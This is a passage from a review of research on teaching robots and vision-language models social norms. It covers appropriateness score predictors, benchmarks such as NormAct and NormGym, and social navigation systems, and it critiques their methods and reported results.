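EDD had the lowest error and the highest correlation with human ratings. Concordance, in the last column, is a stricter measure that also penalises scores with the wrong average or spread.

| Method | RMSE | Correlation | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDD | 0.783 | 0.552 | 0.375 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 0.844 | 0.216 | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-VL, 1.3B | 0.863 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
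| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5B | 0.864 | −0.158 | −0.014 |
| DUCA | 1.273 | 0.269 | 0.069 |
| DARE++ | 1.420 | 0.389 | 0.131 |
| FedLGR | 2.091 | −0.054 | −0.018 |

These baselines make EDD look better than it is. FedLGR's error of 2.091 is worse than that of a program that always answers 3, which could never be wrong by more than two points. The researchers had to adapt FedLGR to six settings, and DUCA and DARE++ to predicting scores, which may explain the poor results. The three vision-language models had no training on the ratings and are very small by current standards.

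RMSE is also a weak measure. LLaVA's scores had a slight negative correlation with people's, yet its error was only 0.08 points larger than EDD's. A program that gave every image the same well-chosen scores would probably have had about the same error as LLaVA. An earlier version of EDD, in the master's thesis *Informing Socially Appropriate Robot Behaviour under Data Distribution Shifts using Continual Learning*, had a slightly lower error of 0.777 but a correlation of only 0.285.

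Comparing versions of the same network is more informative. Forgetting is the average increase in error on earlier settings after training on later ones.

| Version | RMSE | Correlation | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two views, with replay | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Whole image, with replay | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Two views, no replay | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Whole image, no replay | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
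| Two views, all settings at once | 0.76 | 0.57 | – |
| Whole image, all settings at once | 0.75 | 0.58 | – |

Replay reduced forgetting by 0.06, three times as much as separating the views did. Separating the views lowered the error by 0.01, less than the variation between test runs, and gave no advantage when the network learned all the settings together. The whole-image version processed an image in 0.08 seconds. With separate views, this took about 7.5 seconds, almost all of it for segmentation, so people in the room may have moved by the time it finished.

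A cruder separation, which covered only the agents' outlines and used no decoys, performed worse than no separation, with an error of 0.82 and a correlation of 0.51. The cut-out shapes probably still revealed who was there. But this version differed from EDD in both mask shape and the lack of decoys, so it is unclear which difference matters.

The order of the settings made little difference overall. Across five orders, the error stayed between 0.78 and 0.80 and forgetting between 0.02 and 0.04. The error for the home varied more, from 0.84 when the home came last to 0.93 in two orders that alternated between very different settings. Karpinski and colleagues suggest that moving from simple rooms to complex ones may have helped. A simpler explanation for the lower error when the home came last is that the network had just trained on it.

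Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the ratings. If individual ratings have reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With three raters and the MANNERS-DB figures for r, the average has a reliability of 0.58 for vacuuming and 0.12 for carrying cold food. If the newer ratings are similarly noisy, even a perfect model of people's judgments would match these averages poorly. More raters per image might therefore help more than a better network.

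The test images were new, but they came from the same six settings as the training images. The results therefore measure how well the network performs in settings it was trained on, which is easier than performing in a new one.

### Language models, reasons and individual raters

With language models, researchers can predict scores without collecting ratings first. Zhang and Soh turned MANNERS-DB scenes into text and asked two models for ratings. GPT-3.5 had an error of 0.737 and FLAN-T5 0.739, compared with 0.764 for the Bayesian network that learned one action at a time. But in the original study, the version of the network that learned all the actions together had a much lower error than the one used in this comparison. The language models were also weak at reasoning about space and numbers, which matters when the right action depends on distance.

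In *GRACE*, Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024) combine a language model with people's explanations. Their system first predicts whether people would agree about a scene. If it predicts agreement, it uses the language model's scores. Otherwise, a second network adjusts the scores using a person's explanation, for instance that the robot is too close or that people are busy. They tested it on MannersDB+, an extension of MANNERS-DB with 3,000 scenes and three kinds of robot. With GPT-4o as the language model, the error was 1.09 with explanations and 1.21 without. These errors are larger than EDD's, probably because individual ratings vary more than averages.

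The improvement may overstate how much explanations would help a robot. The explanations came from the same people whose ratings the network had to predict, and a comment that the robot is dangerously close almost reveals the rating. The system is also poor at recognising when it needs an explanation. On MannersDB+, its classifiers were right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 45% for people.

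GRACE can also generate a reason from a set of scores. Given a person's scores for a scene with someone lying on a sofa, it correctly generated the reason that people were unavailable. But it produces these reasons without using the scene itself as input. They are guesses about which remarks usually accompany such scores, so they do not show why a robot chose an action.

*StARS* instead predicts how a particular person would rate an action, using the method by which shops recommend products. It represents each person u, scene i and action a by a list of numbers and calculates:

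score = (p_u ⊙ (q_i + h_i) + h_i) · r_a + b_u + b_i + b

Here p_u describes the person's preferences, q_i the scene's properties inferred from the ratings, h_i the scene's visible features, and r_a the action. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the dot does the same and then adds up the results. The last three terms are offsets, for example for people who rate everything highly.

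On MannersDB+, with 444 raters who each contributed about 21 annotations, personalisation reduced the best model's error from 1.26 to 1.09 and raised its correlation from 0.31 to 0.57. Part of the improvement may come from the offsets, which are the same for every action in a scene and so can make the scores more accurate without changing which action ranks first. A robot also needs some ratings from a new user before it can personalise its predictions.

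Recent benchmarks handle disagreement among annotators differently. *RobotEQ* (2026) takes a majority vote, which an expert then checks. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) uses Chinese annotators for videos with Chinese roles, to limit cultural bias, and excludes actions on which annotators disagree too much. A model can therefore do well on this benchmark without learning how to handle disputed norms. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) preserves disagreement by keeping each person's answers to the same 1,800 scenarios, but it covers only ten people.

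### What a score leaves out

Scores have advantages over explicit norms. Nobody has to write a rule for each combination of room, distance and people present, and a network that takes images does not need a symbol for "meeting room". The ratings are also about robots, which avoids the problem of applying human norms to machines.

A low score can mean several things. In MANNERS-DB, people rated carrying food lower in an empty room because there was nobody to serve, and they rated vacuuming lower in a crowded room because it would disturb people. Carrying food in an empty room is pointless or unusual, while vacuuming in a crowded one may break a norm, but a robot that sees only the two scores cannot tell the difference. Similarly, a score of 5 does not show whether an action is required or merely welcome. Someone also has to decide how low a score must be before the robot refuses an order.

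Scores are hard to contest for the same reason. A resident who objects to vacuuming while a baby sleeps cannot find and delete the rule that allows it. Someone would have to add new ratings and retrain the network, which could change other scores. Replay could delay the correction, because the network keeps training on stored examples of the old norm until someone removes or relabels them.

None of these studies used a score predictor to control a physical robot. GRACE, *StARS* and *Mind the Context* all leave real-world tests to future work. Zhang and Soh ran a robot experiment with 65 participants, but it was about people's trust in a robot that passed them utensils. The training images also show the robot from the outside, whereas a real Pepper's camera would show the room from where the robot stands and would miss some of the people because they are behind it.

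## Vision-language models that plan in simulated everyday scenes

Researchers choose actions in advance and have the score predictors rate how appropriate each one is. A household robot, however, will mostly get ordinary requests, such as to fetch a drink, and has to detect on its own that a norm applies. Chowdhury and colleagues found that vision-language models can answer questions about many everyday norms. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models also act on this knowledge when nobody reminds them.

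### Ordinary tasks with an unstated norm

The benchmark consists of 550 scenes in a 3D simulator. Each scene has a goal, which the model is told, and a norm, which it isn't. For example, the model has to reach a trash bin across the road, and the norm is to use the zebra crossing. There are eleven types of task with 50 scenes each, in five groups:

| Norm dimension | What the model should do on the way to its goal |
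|---|---|
| Public rules | Use the crossing; wait in line |
| Etiquette and interaction | Avoid interrupting a conversation; give way; walk up to someone before talking |
| Resource responsibility | Turn off the faucet; put the mop back; wash a used bowl |
| Privacy and ownership | Stay out of a private bedroom; leave a host's belongings alone |
| Social relationship | Offer an elderly person a seat first |

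The model receives a first-person image and a second view of the same scene in which each object has a number. It also receives a list of actions, such as walking to an object, picking something up, speaking to someone or waiting. It outputs a short plan, which the simulator carries out. Picking up a cup is a single action, so the model plans what to do but not how to move an arm.

Each plan gets two scores, which are either 0 or 1, and succeeds only if both are 1:

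R_success = R_goal ∧ R_norm

The program scores only the model's actions, so a model that writes "I should wait my turn" and then walks to the front of the line gets no credit for the norm. For some norms, it also checks the whole course of events. In the road scenes, it detects any step onto the roadway outside the crossing, even if the model reaches the bin safely.

The norm and goal scores need to be read together, because a model can do well on one and fail on the other. In one task, a friend asks for help finding a ball. The model complies with the norm if it stays out of the bedroom and doesn't pick anything up, so it could comply by standing still. It could also reach the goal by taking the ball, which breaks the norm. To satisfy both, it has to tell the friend where the ball is or point to it.

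### Results with and without reminders

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro with three kinds of prompt. A prompt without a cue contains only the task, such as "You need to wash your hands." A category cue adds a general reminder, here to conserve resources. A specific cue states the norm itself, here to turn off running faucets that are not in use.

| Prompt | Complied with the norm | Reached the goal and complied |
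|---|---|---|
| No cue | 26.4% | 21.8% |
| Category cue | 43.5% | 33.9% |
| Specific cue | 63.9% | 49.6% |

Without a cue, the models reached the goal in 67.3% of trials. (A revised version of the paper gives 67.4% for goals and 24.7% for norms.) The models reached the goal but broke the norm in 751 of the 1,650 trials, so about two thirds of the plans that reached the goal were socially unacceptable by the benchmark's standards.

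The category cues provide the clearest evidence that the models know more than they use. A reminder to conserve resources doesn't mention faucets, yet it raised compliance in the hand-washing scenes from 21% to 57%. The models must have supplied the rest themselves. The effect varied greatly between tasks, however:

| Task | No cue | Category cue | Specific cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a host's belongings alone | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
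| Staying out of private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Turning off faucets | 21.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Waiting in line | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Crossing the road | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Washing used dishes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |

Telling the models to use the crosswalk made almost no difference, so forgetting the norm can't be the main problem there. The action list lets a model walk to an object but not choose its route, so to use the crosswalk it probably has to select something at the crosswalk as an intermediate stop. Zhao and colleagues also suspect that the available actions or the scoring rules don't fit some of the tasks.

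In the dishes task, the instruction is to eat some bread, but the norm also requires the model to wash a used bowl. Many people who took a piece of bread would not consider the bowl theirs to wash, so the compliance rate of zero may reflect an unclear scene. Leaving this task out would raise average compliance without a cue to only 29%, so the main result doesn't depend on it. But the 50 scenes of each type are variations on one situation, so the benchmark's 550 scenes cover only eleven norms.

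### Failures after the norm is stated

Even with the norm in the prompt, half of the plans failed. Another language model sorted the failures by their main cause:

| Cause | No cue | Specific cue |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognise that a norm applies | 757 | 204 |
| It has the relevant information but chooses the wrong action, object or order | 160 | 126 |
| It fails to balance the goal and the norm | 111 | 380 |

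Most of the remaining failures came from misreading the scene. A specific cue made these less common too, but it hardly changed the number of plans with the wrong action. Specifying exactly which norm applies therefore doesn't ensure that a model can turn it into a sequence of steps.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase in the last row to models following the norm but giving up the goal. This happened in a task where the model is lost and has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. When the prompt stated the norm, compliance rose from 69% to 93%, but success fell from 56% to 43%, apparently because some models avoided interrupting anyone by not getting directions.

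But this explanation can account for only part of the increase. With specific cues, 63.9% of plans complied and 49.6% succeeded, so 14.3%, or about 236 plans, kept the norm without reaching the goal. At least 144 of the 380 plans in the last row must therefore have broken the norm. The category was also meant to include plans that put the goal first. The labels are somewhat unreliable. A researcher who could see the program's answers checked 120 of them and agreed with 97.

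### Scene evidence and retrieved norms

To find out what the models lack, Zhao and colleagues kept Gemini 3 Pro as the planner and changed only the extra information in its prompt. One condition added an evidence cue, which points out something visible, such as a marked zebra crossing, without stating the rule. In another, a program retrieved written norms from *NormBank* (2023), which holds more than 150,000 entries, each labelling a behaviour in a certain setting as expected, normal or taboo. The program searched for entries that matched the task, the visible objects and the location, and added the five best matches to the prompt.

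| Information in the prompt | Complied | Reached the goal | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 26.7% | 77.3% | 24.2% |
| Category cue | 49.3% | 78.4% | 41.6% |
| Specific cue | 70.7% | 71.6% | 56.5% |
| Evidence cue | 67.1% | 67.5% | 50.2% |
| Norms from *NormBank* | 24.5% | 83.6% | 23.1% |
| Cue from NormPredictor | 50.0% | 76.2% | 46.7% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the difference between 67.1% and 24.5% that the model has enough social knowledge and that recognising which norm applies to the scene is harder. The category cues support the claim about knowledge. The comparison between evidence and retrieved norms is weaker support, because the two conditions also differ in ways other than the kind of information they provide.

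The evidence cues were tailored to each task's hidden norm, whereas a search program picked the retrieved norms. If the five retrieved entries were unrelated to the hidden norm, the result shows only that irrelevant norms don't help. This could easily happen, because *NormBank* contains norms that extra details can overturn, so an entry may match the objects in a scene but not the people's roles. Comparing the evidence cue with the specific cue is fairer, since both target the right norm. The specific cue, which states the norm, worked slightly better than the evidence cue. Even the category cue, which describes nothing in the scene, raised compliance to 49%.

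The evidence cues also hint at the norm. Mentioning only the zebra crossing, out of everything visible on a street, suggests that the crossing matters. The cue for the private rooms hints more openly that the model should stay out. With this cue, the model complied in 94% of those scenes but succeeded in only 20%, because it avoided the bedroom without finding another way to help.

Giving the model a neutral description of everything in the scene would be a better test. If this worked as well as the evidence cues, the model's problem would be failing to detect the crossing. If it didn't, the model would be detecting the crossing but failing to treat it as relevant. A robot's designers would need to know which, because a better camera or image encoder might fix the first problem but probably not the second.

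Results from egocentric video suggest that models have more trouble reasoning about norms than perceiving the scene. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 clips filmed from a person's point of view. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the duty to help conflicts with the need to stay safe. A model has to choose the most appropriate of five options and the best reason for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both answers right in 53.7% of cases, compared with 92.4% for people. The researchers attributed more than 70% of the models' errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception.

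All the models in that test are now well out of date, and the human score is high partly because, when the researchers built the benchmark, two people had to agree on each answer or the researchers settled it. The questions also prompt the model to consider appropriateness, so it only has to weigh the norms against each other, whereas a planner must first notice that a norm applies. A model could therefore do well on *EgoNormia* and still cut in line when someone asks it to pick up a parcel.

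In that study, when Rezaei and colleagues retrieved similar examples from their own dataset and gave them to a model, its performance improved by 10% on new clips and nearly doubled on videos of robots. Retrieved norms may therefore still help a planner, despite the failure with *NormBank*. Examples that closely match the current scene may work better than general statements.

### A small model that writes the reminders

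People can't write a cue for every scene a robot will encounter, so Zhao and colleagues trained a small vision-language model to write them. This model, NormPredictor (NormPerceptor in the first version of the paper), receives the image and the goal and writes a short description of the scene and the norm it implies. The planner receives this text along with its usual input. To train NormPredictor, they generated 1,100 artificial images, 100 for each type of task, and had a larger language model write the descriptions.

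With these cues, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 46.7% of scenes, almost twice as many as without them. It complied about as often as it did when given a category cue, but it reached the goal more often when it complied.

NormPredictor was trained and tested on the same eleven norms. The test images were new, but the model only had to recognise which of eleven familiar situations each image showed. Homes have far more than eleven norms, and the experiment doesn't show whether NormPredictor could identify one it wasn't trained on. The researchers also tested it with only one planner.

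A check of the cues themselves found that 67.3% of them stated the right norm without misleading advice. Accuracy ranged from 34% for waiting in line to 100% for giving priority to an elderly person. A correct cue often wasn't enough, though:

| Task | Correct cues | Success with the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out of private rooms | 94% | 16% |
| Turning off faucets | 72% | 28% |
| Avoiding interruption | 50% | 74% |

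The two columns come from different versions of the paper, so the comparison is only approximate, but the difference for private rooms is large enough to matter. There, the planner usually received the right norm and still failed, much as it did with the handwritten evidence cue. For interruptions the reverse happened, probably because the planner often behaved well even without a cue. Improving the system would therefore require work on the planner for some norms and on the cues for others.

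### Fifty norms that no model could know in advance

A model can recognise a queue or a zebra crossing from its training data, but communities also have local norms that are not in any dataset. *NormGym* uses 50 arbitrary norms to test whether an agent can learn such norms from people.

The agent is a newcomer in a small grid world laid out as a café. Simulated residents walk around with their own goals, and each agent wears orange, green or blue. The norms fall into four families:

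| Family | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must form a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Each colour has its own seating area |

An agent is physically able to break a norm, but when it does, a red cross visible to everyone appears next to it for one turn. The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels everything it can gain.

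The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step, it chooses an action and writes down its current belief about the norm. At least one resident ignores the norm, so the newcomer may see someone else receive a red cross. The newcomer is then tested using its final belief in six new episodes, three in the café and three in another place, such as a library or a bank. In every test episode, the shortest route breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't pass by luck. It succeeds only if it reaches both goals without a violation.

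Newer models from all three developers have appeared since the tests with simulated household scenes, and *NormGym* includes one from each:

| Agent | Success in the café | Success in a new place | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
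| People (best result for each norm) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Four smaller open models succeeded in at most 4% of episodes. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its success rate, so it had mostly lacked the norm rather than the ability to follow it. The models performed almost as well in a new place, which suggests that what they did learn was more general than a route through the café.

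The human figure in the table uses the best person's result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. This shows that the tasks are solvable, but a typical person may do worse. The order of the two leading models is uncertain because all the test episodes for a norm depend on a single learning run.

### How the newcomers learned

The models' beliefs improved most after the models broke a norm themselves, less after another agent received a red cross, and hardly at all when others behaved correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to stay more than six cells away from anyone wearing a different colour. Over 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without receiving a red cross, but the model kept its belief until it was penalised itself. People reported relying mainly on watching others, or on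 both watching others and their own experience.

The design of the agent's memory may explain part of this difference. The text given to the model at each step records its own recent violations but not those of others. A resident's red cross appears only in the image for that turn, so the model loses this information unless it writes it in its notes. This doesn't account for the 173 moves, since the memory does include other agents' recent positions, but a fair comparison would require recording everyone's violations in the same way.

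A robot that learns norms mainly from its own violations would have to offend people once for each norm. It might not find out about every offence, because people may say nothing or complain later to someone else.

Familiar customs can even mislead the model. In a follow-up test, all residents had an extra habit unrelated to the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol still performed perfectly on six of eight norms. In one of the other two cases, the norm was a ban on leaving through the bottom door, and the habit was pausing after every move. The model took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

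The beliefs also contained many rules that didn't exist. For Claude Opus 5, which had the highest success rate, 43% of the rules it wrote down were unsupported additions to the real norm. In one case it described the correct queue but added a required exit route and areas to avoid. Such additions may not lower an agent's score if it can reach its goals anyway. But they would mislead someone who read the list to find out what the agent had learned, and a robot with these beliefs might take pointless detours.

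*NormGym* tells the model in its prompts that the group follows a social norm and that its task is to infer it. The model therefore never has to think of norms on its own, the step that caused most failures in the household scenes. A robot in a care home would have to notice without a prompt that people there have their own customs, and then work out what these are.

Training helped more with judging behaviour than with acting. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permissible actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. On norms it had not seen in training, 53% of its judgments were correct before training, which is close to guessing, and 84% were correct afterwards. When the same model had to act in the café, learn an unfamiliar norm and reach its goals, it succeeded in 13.7% of episodes, up from none before training.

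## Vision-language models on robots that move among people

The simulators in these benchmarks pause until the model answers, whereas a real robot and the people around it keep moving while the model processes an image. Researchers have nevertheless put vision-language models (VLMs) on wheeled and four-legged robots, because acceptable movement depends on details that a distance sensor misses, such as whether two people are talking to each other.

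### Norms of movement and their costs

People sharing a corridor follow several norms at once. They keep some distance from strangers, pass on the customary side (the right, in North America), join a queue at its end and walk around a conversation instead of through it. Distance affects people's reactions as well as their comfort. Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) found in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* that people in a café typically turned to look at an approaching robot when it was about 1.2 metres away. Edward Hall's theory of personal space puts the boundary between personal and social distance at the same point.

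Conventional controllers represent such norms as costs. One common controller, the dynamic window approach (DWA), repeatedly lists the speeds and turning rates that the robot could reach next, scores each combination and carries out the cheapest. With a social term, the score is:

C = α·C_goal + β·C_obstacle + γ·C_social

The three weights set the relative importance of progress towards the goal, collisions and social norms. To model personal distance, designers often surround each person with a bell-shaped penalty that decreases with distance from that person.

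Adding up a separate cost for each person works poorly for conversations. If two people stand 2 metres apart and each adds a cost of 0.14 at a distance of 1 metre, the point midway between them has a cost of 0.28, whether they are talking or waiting for different buses. Raising the cost of every such gap would make the robot take needless detours around strangers. Grouping people by their positions and movements helps only if the groups are right. Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, tested a controller that groups people this way in four staged scenes, and it failed in all of them because it grouped people incorrectly.

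A robot may also cut through a queue if the way around is long enough, as with the planners that penalize violations. A hard constraint prevents this by ruling out the path through the queue.

### Coupling a slow model to a fast controller

A VLM can supply the missing information about a scene, but that information must be in a form the controller can use. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) reviews the ways of passing it on. In the paper's general scheme, the VLM's output can become a subgoal, a suggested motion, a set of cost weights or a hard constraint, while the controller remains responsible for safe movement.

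When the model outputs a subgoal, such as the end of a queue, an ordinary planner finds the route. This approach suits norms about where to stand better than norms about how to get there.

Cost weights affect the robot's whole movement. In *LISN* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a VLM adjusts the weights of a social-force controller, which adds up a pull towards the goal and pushes away from people and obstacles. When the robot has to follow someone, the prompt specifies a weight of 2.0 for people and 0.5 for the goal. The VLM can also add a penalty for entering a region, such as a hospital ward. In a simulated hospital and warehouse, the system succeeded in 91.3% of runs on average. In one of the five tasks, a user tells the robot to hurry to a forklift and allows it to ignore safety signs, so the benchmark lets a user suspend a norm without any check that they have the authority to do so.

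Another approach lets the model choose among paths that a planner has already found. Fang's team draws three to six collision-free paths on the camera image, and the model returns the number of the most acceptable one. The model doesn't have to calculate distances or speeds, but it can't choose a good path that the planner didn't propose.

Researchers can also train a smaller model to imitate a large one. Fang's team had GPT-4o choose paths in 4,851 images from SCAND, a collection of recordings of robots that people steered through public places. They trained the much smaller Qwen-2.5 7B on these choices. The small model answers faster, but its training does not distinguish GPT-4o's good choices from bad ones.

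Some models output movement commands directly. Cai and colleagues consider this harder to make safe and conclude that designs combining a VLM with a conventional controller are currently among the most practical.

### How far a robot travels during one call

The time these systems take to answer varies widely. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports an average of 0.158 seconds per answer for its own system and 9.07 seconds for an earlier one, VLM-Nav. Three systems tested on physical robots had delays between these two: *VLM-Social-Nav* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4V; *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026), which reached Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite over a mobile network; and *G2-Nav* (Liao, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.4 Nano online.

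| System | Time per answer | Distance covered at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* | 0.158 s | 0.16 m |
| Peng and colleagues | 1.5–3 s | 1.5–3 m |
| Song and colleagues | 2–3 s | 2–3 m |
| Liao and colleagues | 4 s | 4 m |
| VLM-Nav | 9.07 s | 9.07 m |

Cai and colleagues report that local control usually runs at about 10 updates per second or more. At 10 updates per second, a robot moving at 1 m/s (the speed limit for Liao's robot) travels 10 centimetres between updates, and its controller makes 40 decisions during a four-second call. If someone is walking towards the robot at the same speed, the gap between them shrinks by 8 metres in those four seconds.

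The controller therefore has to act before the answer arrives. Liao's system gives each newly detected person a medium social cost until the VLM has assessed them. A separate, faster check looks for lidar points in the robot's path that don't belong to any known object, and makes that area very expensive to enter. (Lidar measures distances with a laser.)

Peng's team deals with answers that arrive late. Their planner proposes new paths at every update and gives a bonus to those that resemble the path the model chose earlier. The bonus shrinks with the age Δt of the answer:

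w = exp(−Δt / τ)

The constant τ is typically 3 to 5 seconds. With τ = 4 seconds, an answer keeps 47% of its original weight after 3 seconds and 14% after 8 seconds.

On five pavement routes, a person had to take over from the robot 3.49 times per 100 metres when it used the planner alone. This rose to 8.15 when the robot followed the model's last chosen path until the next answer came. The best way of blending the planner with the model's advice reduced it to 0.87. These takeovers were mostly about leaving the pavement or hitting something, so they don't measure how often the robot was rude.

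The decay also applies at the same rate to all advice, even though some advice stays valid longer. "Keep right" remains valid for the length of a corridor, while "pass behind the man with the suitcase" is useless once he has moved. The controller cannot determine from a chosen path which kind of reason led to it.

### VLM-Social-Nav from camera to wheels

Song and colleagues mounted a lidar, a camera and a laptop on a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot. An object detector, YOLO, detects people, gestures and doors in the camera images. The system queries GPT-4V only when YOLO detects one of these. Otherwise, the DWA planner drives the robot without a social cost term.

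The prompt contains the image, the robot's current direction and speed, and a list of etiquette reminders, including "Move to the right when passing by a person" and a reminder not to obstruct people's paths. The model must answer with a direction (left, straight or right) and a speed instruction (slow down, speed up, constant or stop).

A program translates this answer into a target speed v_h and a target turning rate ω_h. It then compares every movement that DWA is considering with this target:

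C_social = w_l·|v − v_h| + w_a·|ω − ω_h|

Suppose the robot is driving straight ahead at 0.28 m/s, the speed in the published example, and the model outputs "right" and "slow down". For illustration, let slowing down subtract 0.1 m/s, a right turn be −0.4 radians per second, and both weights be 1. Slowing down and turning right then has a cost of 0, continuing straight at 0.28 m/s has a cost of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and turning left at the same speed has a cost of 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. If there is a wall on the right, the obstacle cost can still outweigh the model's advice.

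The researchers tested four situations with seven participants each. Each participant walked a set route three times per method, which gives 21 runs per method in each situation, and rated the robot on a five-point scale. Each cell below gives the result for DWA alone, then the result with the VLM. Collision counts include runs in which a researcher stepped in to prevent a collision.

| Situation | Successful runs | Runs with a collision | Rating |
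|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting head-on | 21 / 21 | 6 / 3 | 3.99 / 4.31 |
| Meeting head-on, person signals "stop" | 0 / 21 | 4 / 0 | 3.38 / 4.28 |
| Crossing paths | 19 / 21 | 4 / 1 | 3.57 / 4.35 |
| Narrow doorway | 21 / 21 | 8 / 2 | 3.59 / 4.04 |

A third method, which imitated the human drivers in SCAND, did worse than both on almost every measure.

Song and colleagues report that the VLM raised the success rate by 27 percentage points. But 21 of the 23 additional successes come from the "stop" gesture. Success there meant reacting to the gesture, and DWA had only a lidar to detect it. The fall in collisions, from 22 to 6 in 84 runs, is better evidence because it occurred in all four situations.

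The robot mostly passed people on the right, whereas DWA alone used either side. Since the prompt included an instruction to keep right, this shows that the system can turn a written norm into movement, but not that the model would have chosen the correct side without that instruction. A fixed penalty for steering left might have worked equally well in this situation, though it would not have helped with gestures.

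At the doorway, the robot was supposed to wait outside and let the person through. DWA alone often failed to find a path and froze, which looked much like waiting. Its ratings were closer to the VLM's there than in the other situations with crossing paths or gestures. Participants could judge only what the robot did, so their ratings can't distinguish courtesy from a planning failure.

### Later systems and repeat tests

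Fang's team implemented VLM-Social-Nav on Spot, a four-legged robot, and compared it with their own system in scenes with several people. VLM-Social-Nav failed to reach the goal within 90 seconds in two of these scenes. In one, where two people walked together talking while a third walked alone, it stopped and turned in front of a pedestrian. In the other, where people queued at a vending machine, it kept turning right until it was stuck in front of an obstacle. Song and colleagues had themselves warned that "left" and "right" may not be enough when several groups are present.

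The path-selecting system reached its goal in all four scenes without entering the areas that the researchers had marked as socially off limits. The other two scenes involved a photographer with a model, and a person on a ladder who might fall. Each result is the average of only three trials, in which people stood or walked where the researchers had told them to.

Some of this success came from the planner, which predicts where people will walk over the next 2.4 seconds. With this prediction, only 9% of its proposed paths crossed a group, compared with 39% without any prediction. The VLM therefore chose from a list that already left out most of the paths that would cross a group. The VLM receives only the current image, so it can miss the end of a queue that extends beyond the camera's view.

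The path-selecting system did badly in Liao's experiment, in which six methods each completed six runs through a crowded campus corridor 150 metres long. A supervisor had to intervene 21 times with the path-selecting system, only twice with DWA, which has no social knowledge, and never with Liao's own system. But Liao's team didn't test the path-selecting system as Fang's team had built it, because they replaced its specially trained model with the general one that their own system used.

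Liao's system asks the VLM to score each relevant person or object from 1 to 5, with higher scores for greater danger. Every score s_j sets the height of a bell-shaped cost around the position x_j, stretched according to the velocity v_j:

C_obj = Σ s_j · N(x_j, Σ(v_j))

In a separate test on SCAND recordings, the planned paths were on average 0.55 metres from those of the human drivers. Without the model's scores, the average distance rose to 1.12 metres, so the scores clearly influenced the route. It is less clear whether people in the corridor found the robot polite, because nobody asked them. The measures were time, distance, interventions and time spent within 0.3 metres of any obstacle. A plain social-force controller spent less time that close to obstacles (4.4 seconds compared with 6.9).

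### A rubbish bin that has to decide whom to approach

A robot that offers people a service has to come near them. Bu and colleagues studied this with a large rubbish bin on a hoverboard base, equipped with a depth camera, microphones and a lidar. For five days, a researcher steered it by remote control through a university café at lunchtime. The researcher sent it towards people who were busy or talking, to record refusals as well as invitations. Of 106 approaches, 42 ended with someone throwing rubbish into the bin.

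Bu's team used these recordings to build a program that chooses between approaching, leaving and "probing", which means continuing as before to gather more evidence. It calls a VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, when a small classifier detects from someone's head movement that they have shifted their gaze, or when the robot comes within 1.2 metres of a person who has not reacted. The VLM describes the person's behaviour five times independently, further prompts combine the descriptions, and a final prompt selects the action.

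The researchers tested the program on recordings of 30 encounters. It called the VLM 129 times, whereas calling it for every visible person every two seconds would have taken 487 calls. The program picked the right moment for 43 of 53 people, while a rule based on distance alone did so for 18.

The VLM's interpretations were less reliable. After a gaze shift, 60% of its descriptions were correct. The chosen actions were correct 73% or 74% of the time, depending on how the program combined the descriptions. One expert, who had also helped label the data, judged both. For a rough comparison, 60% of all the approaches in the café ended without any rubbish, so a robot that always left would often have been right too. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare their program with simple rules.

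The program has never controlled the robot, and its timing would make that difficult. The video clip for a gaze shift includes the two seconds after it, so even an instant answer would come two seconds late. People typically look up when the robot is 1.2 metres away, and at 1 m/s it would travel 2 metres in that time. It would have to slow down or stop while it waited, and a large bin that stops next to a table may seem intrusive.

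### Where the norm is stored

These systems differ in whether anyone can find the norm that the robot follows.

| System | Where the norm is | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | A sentence in the prompt | Edit the sentence |
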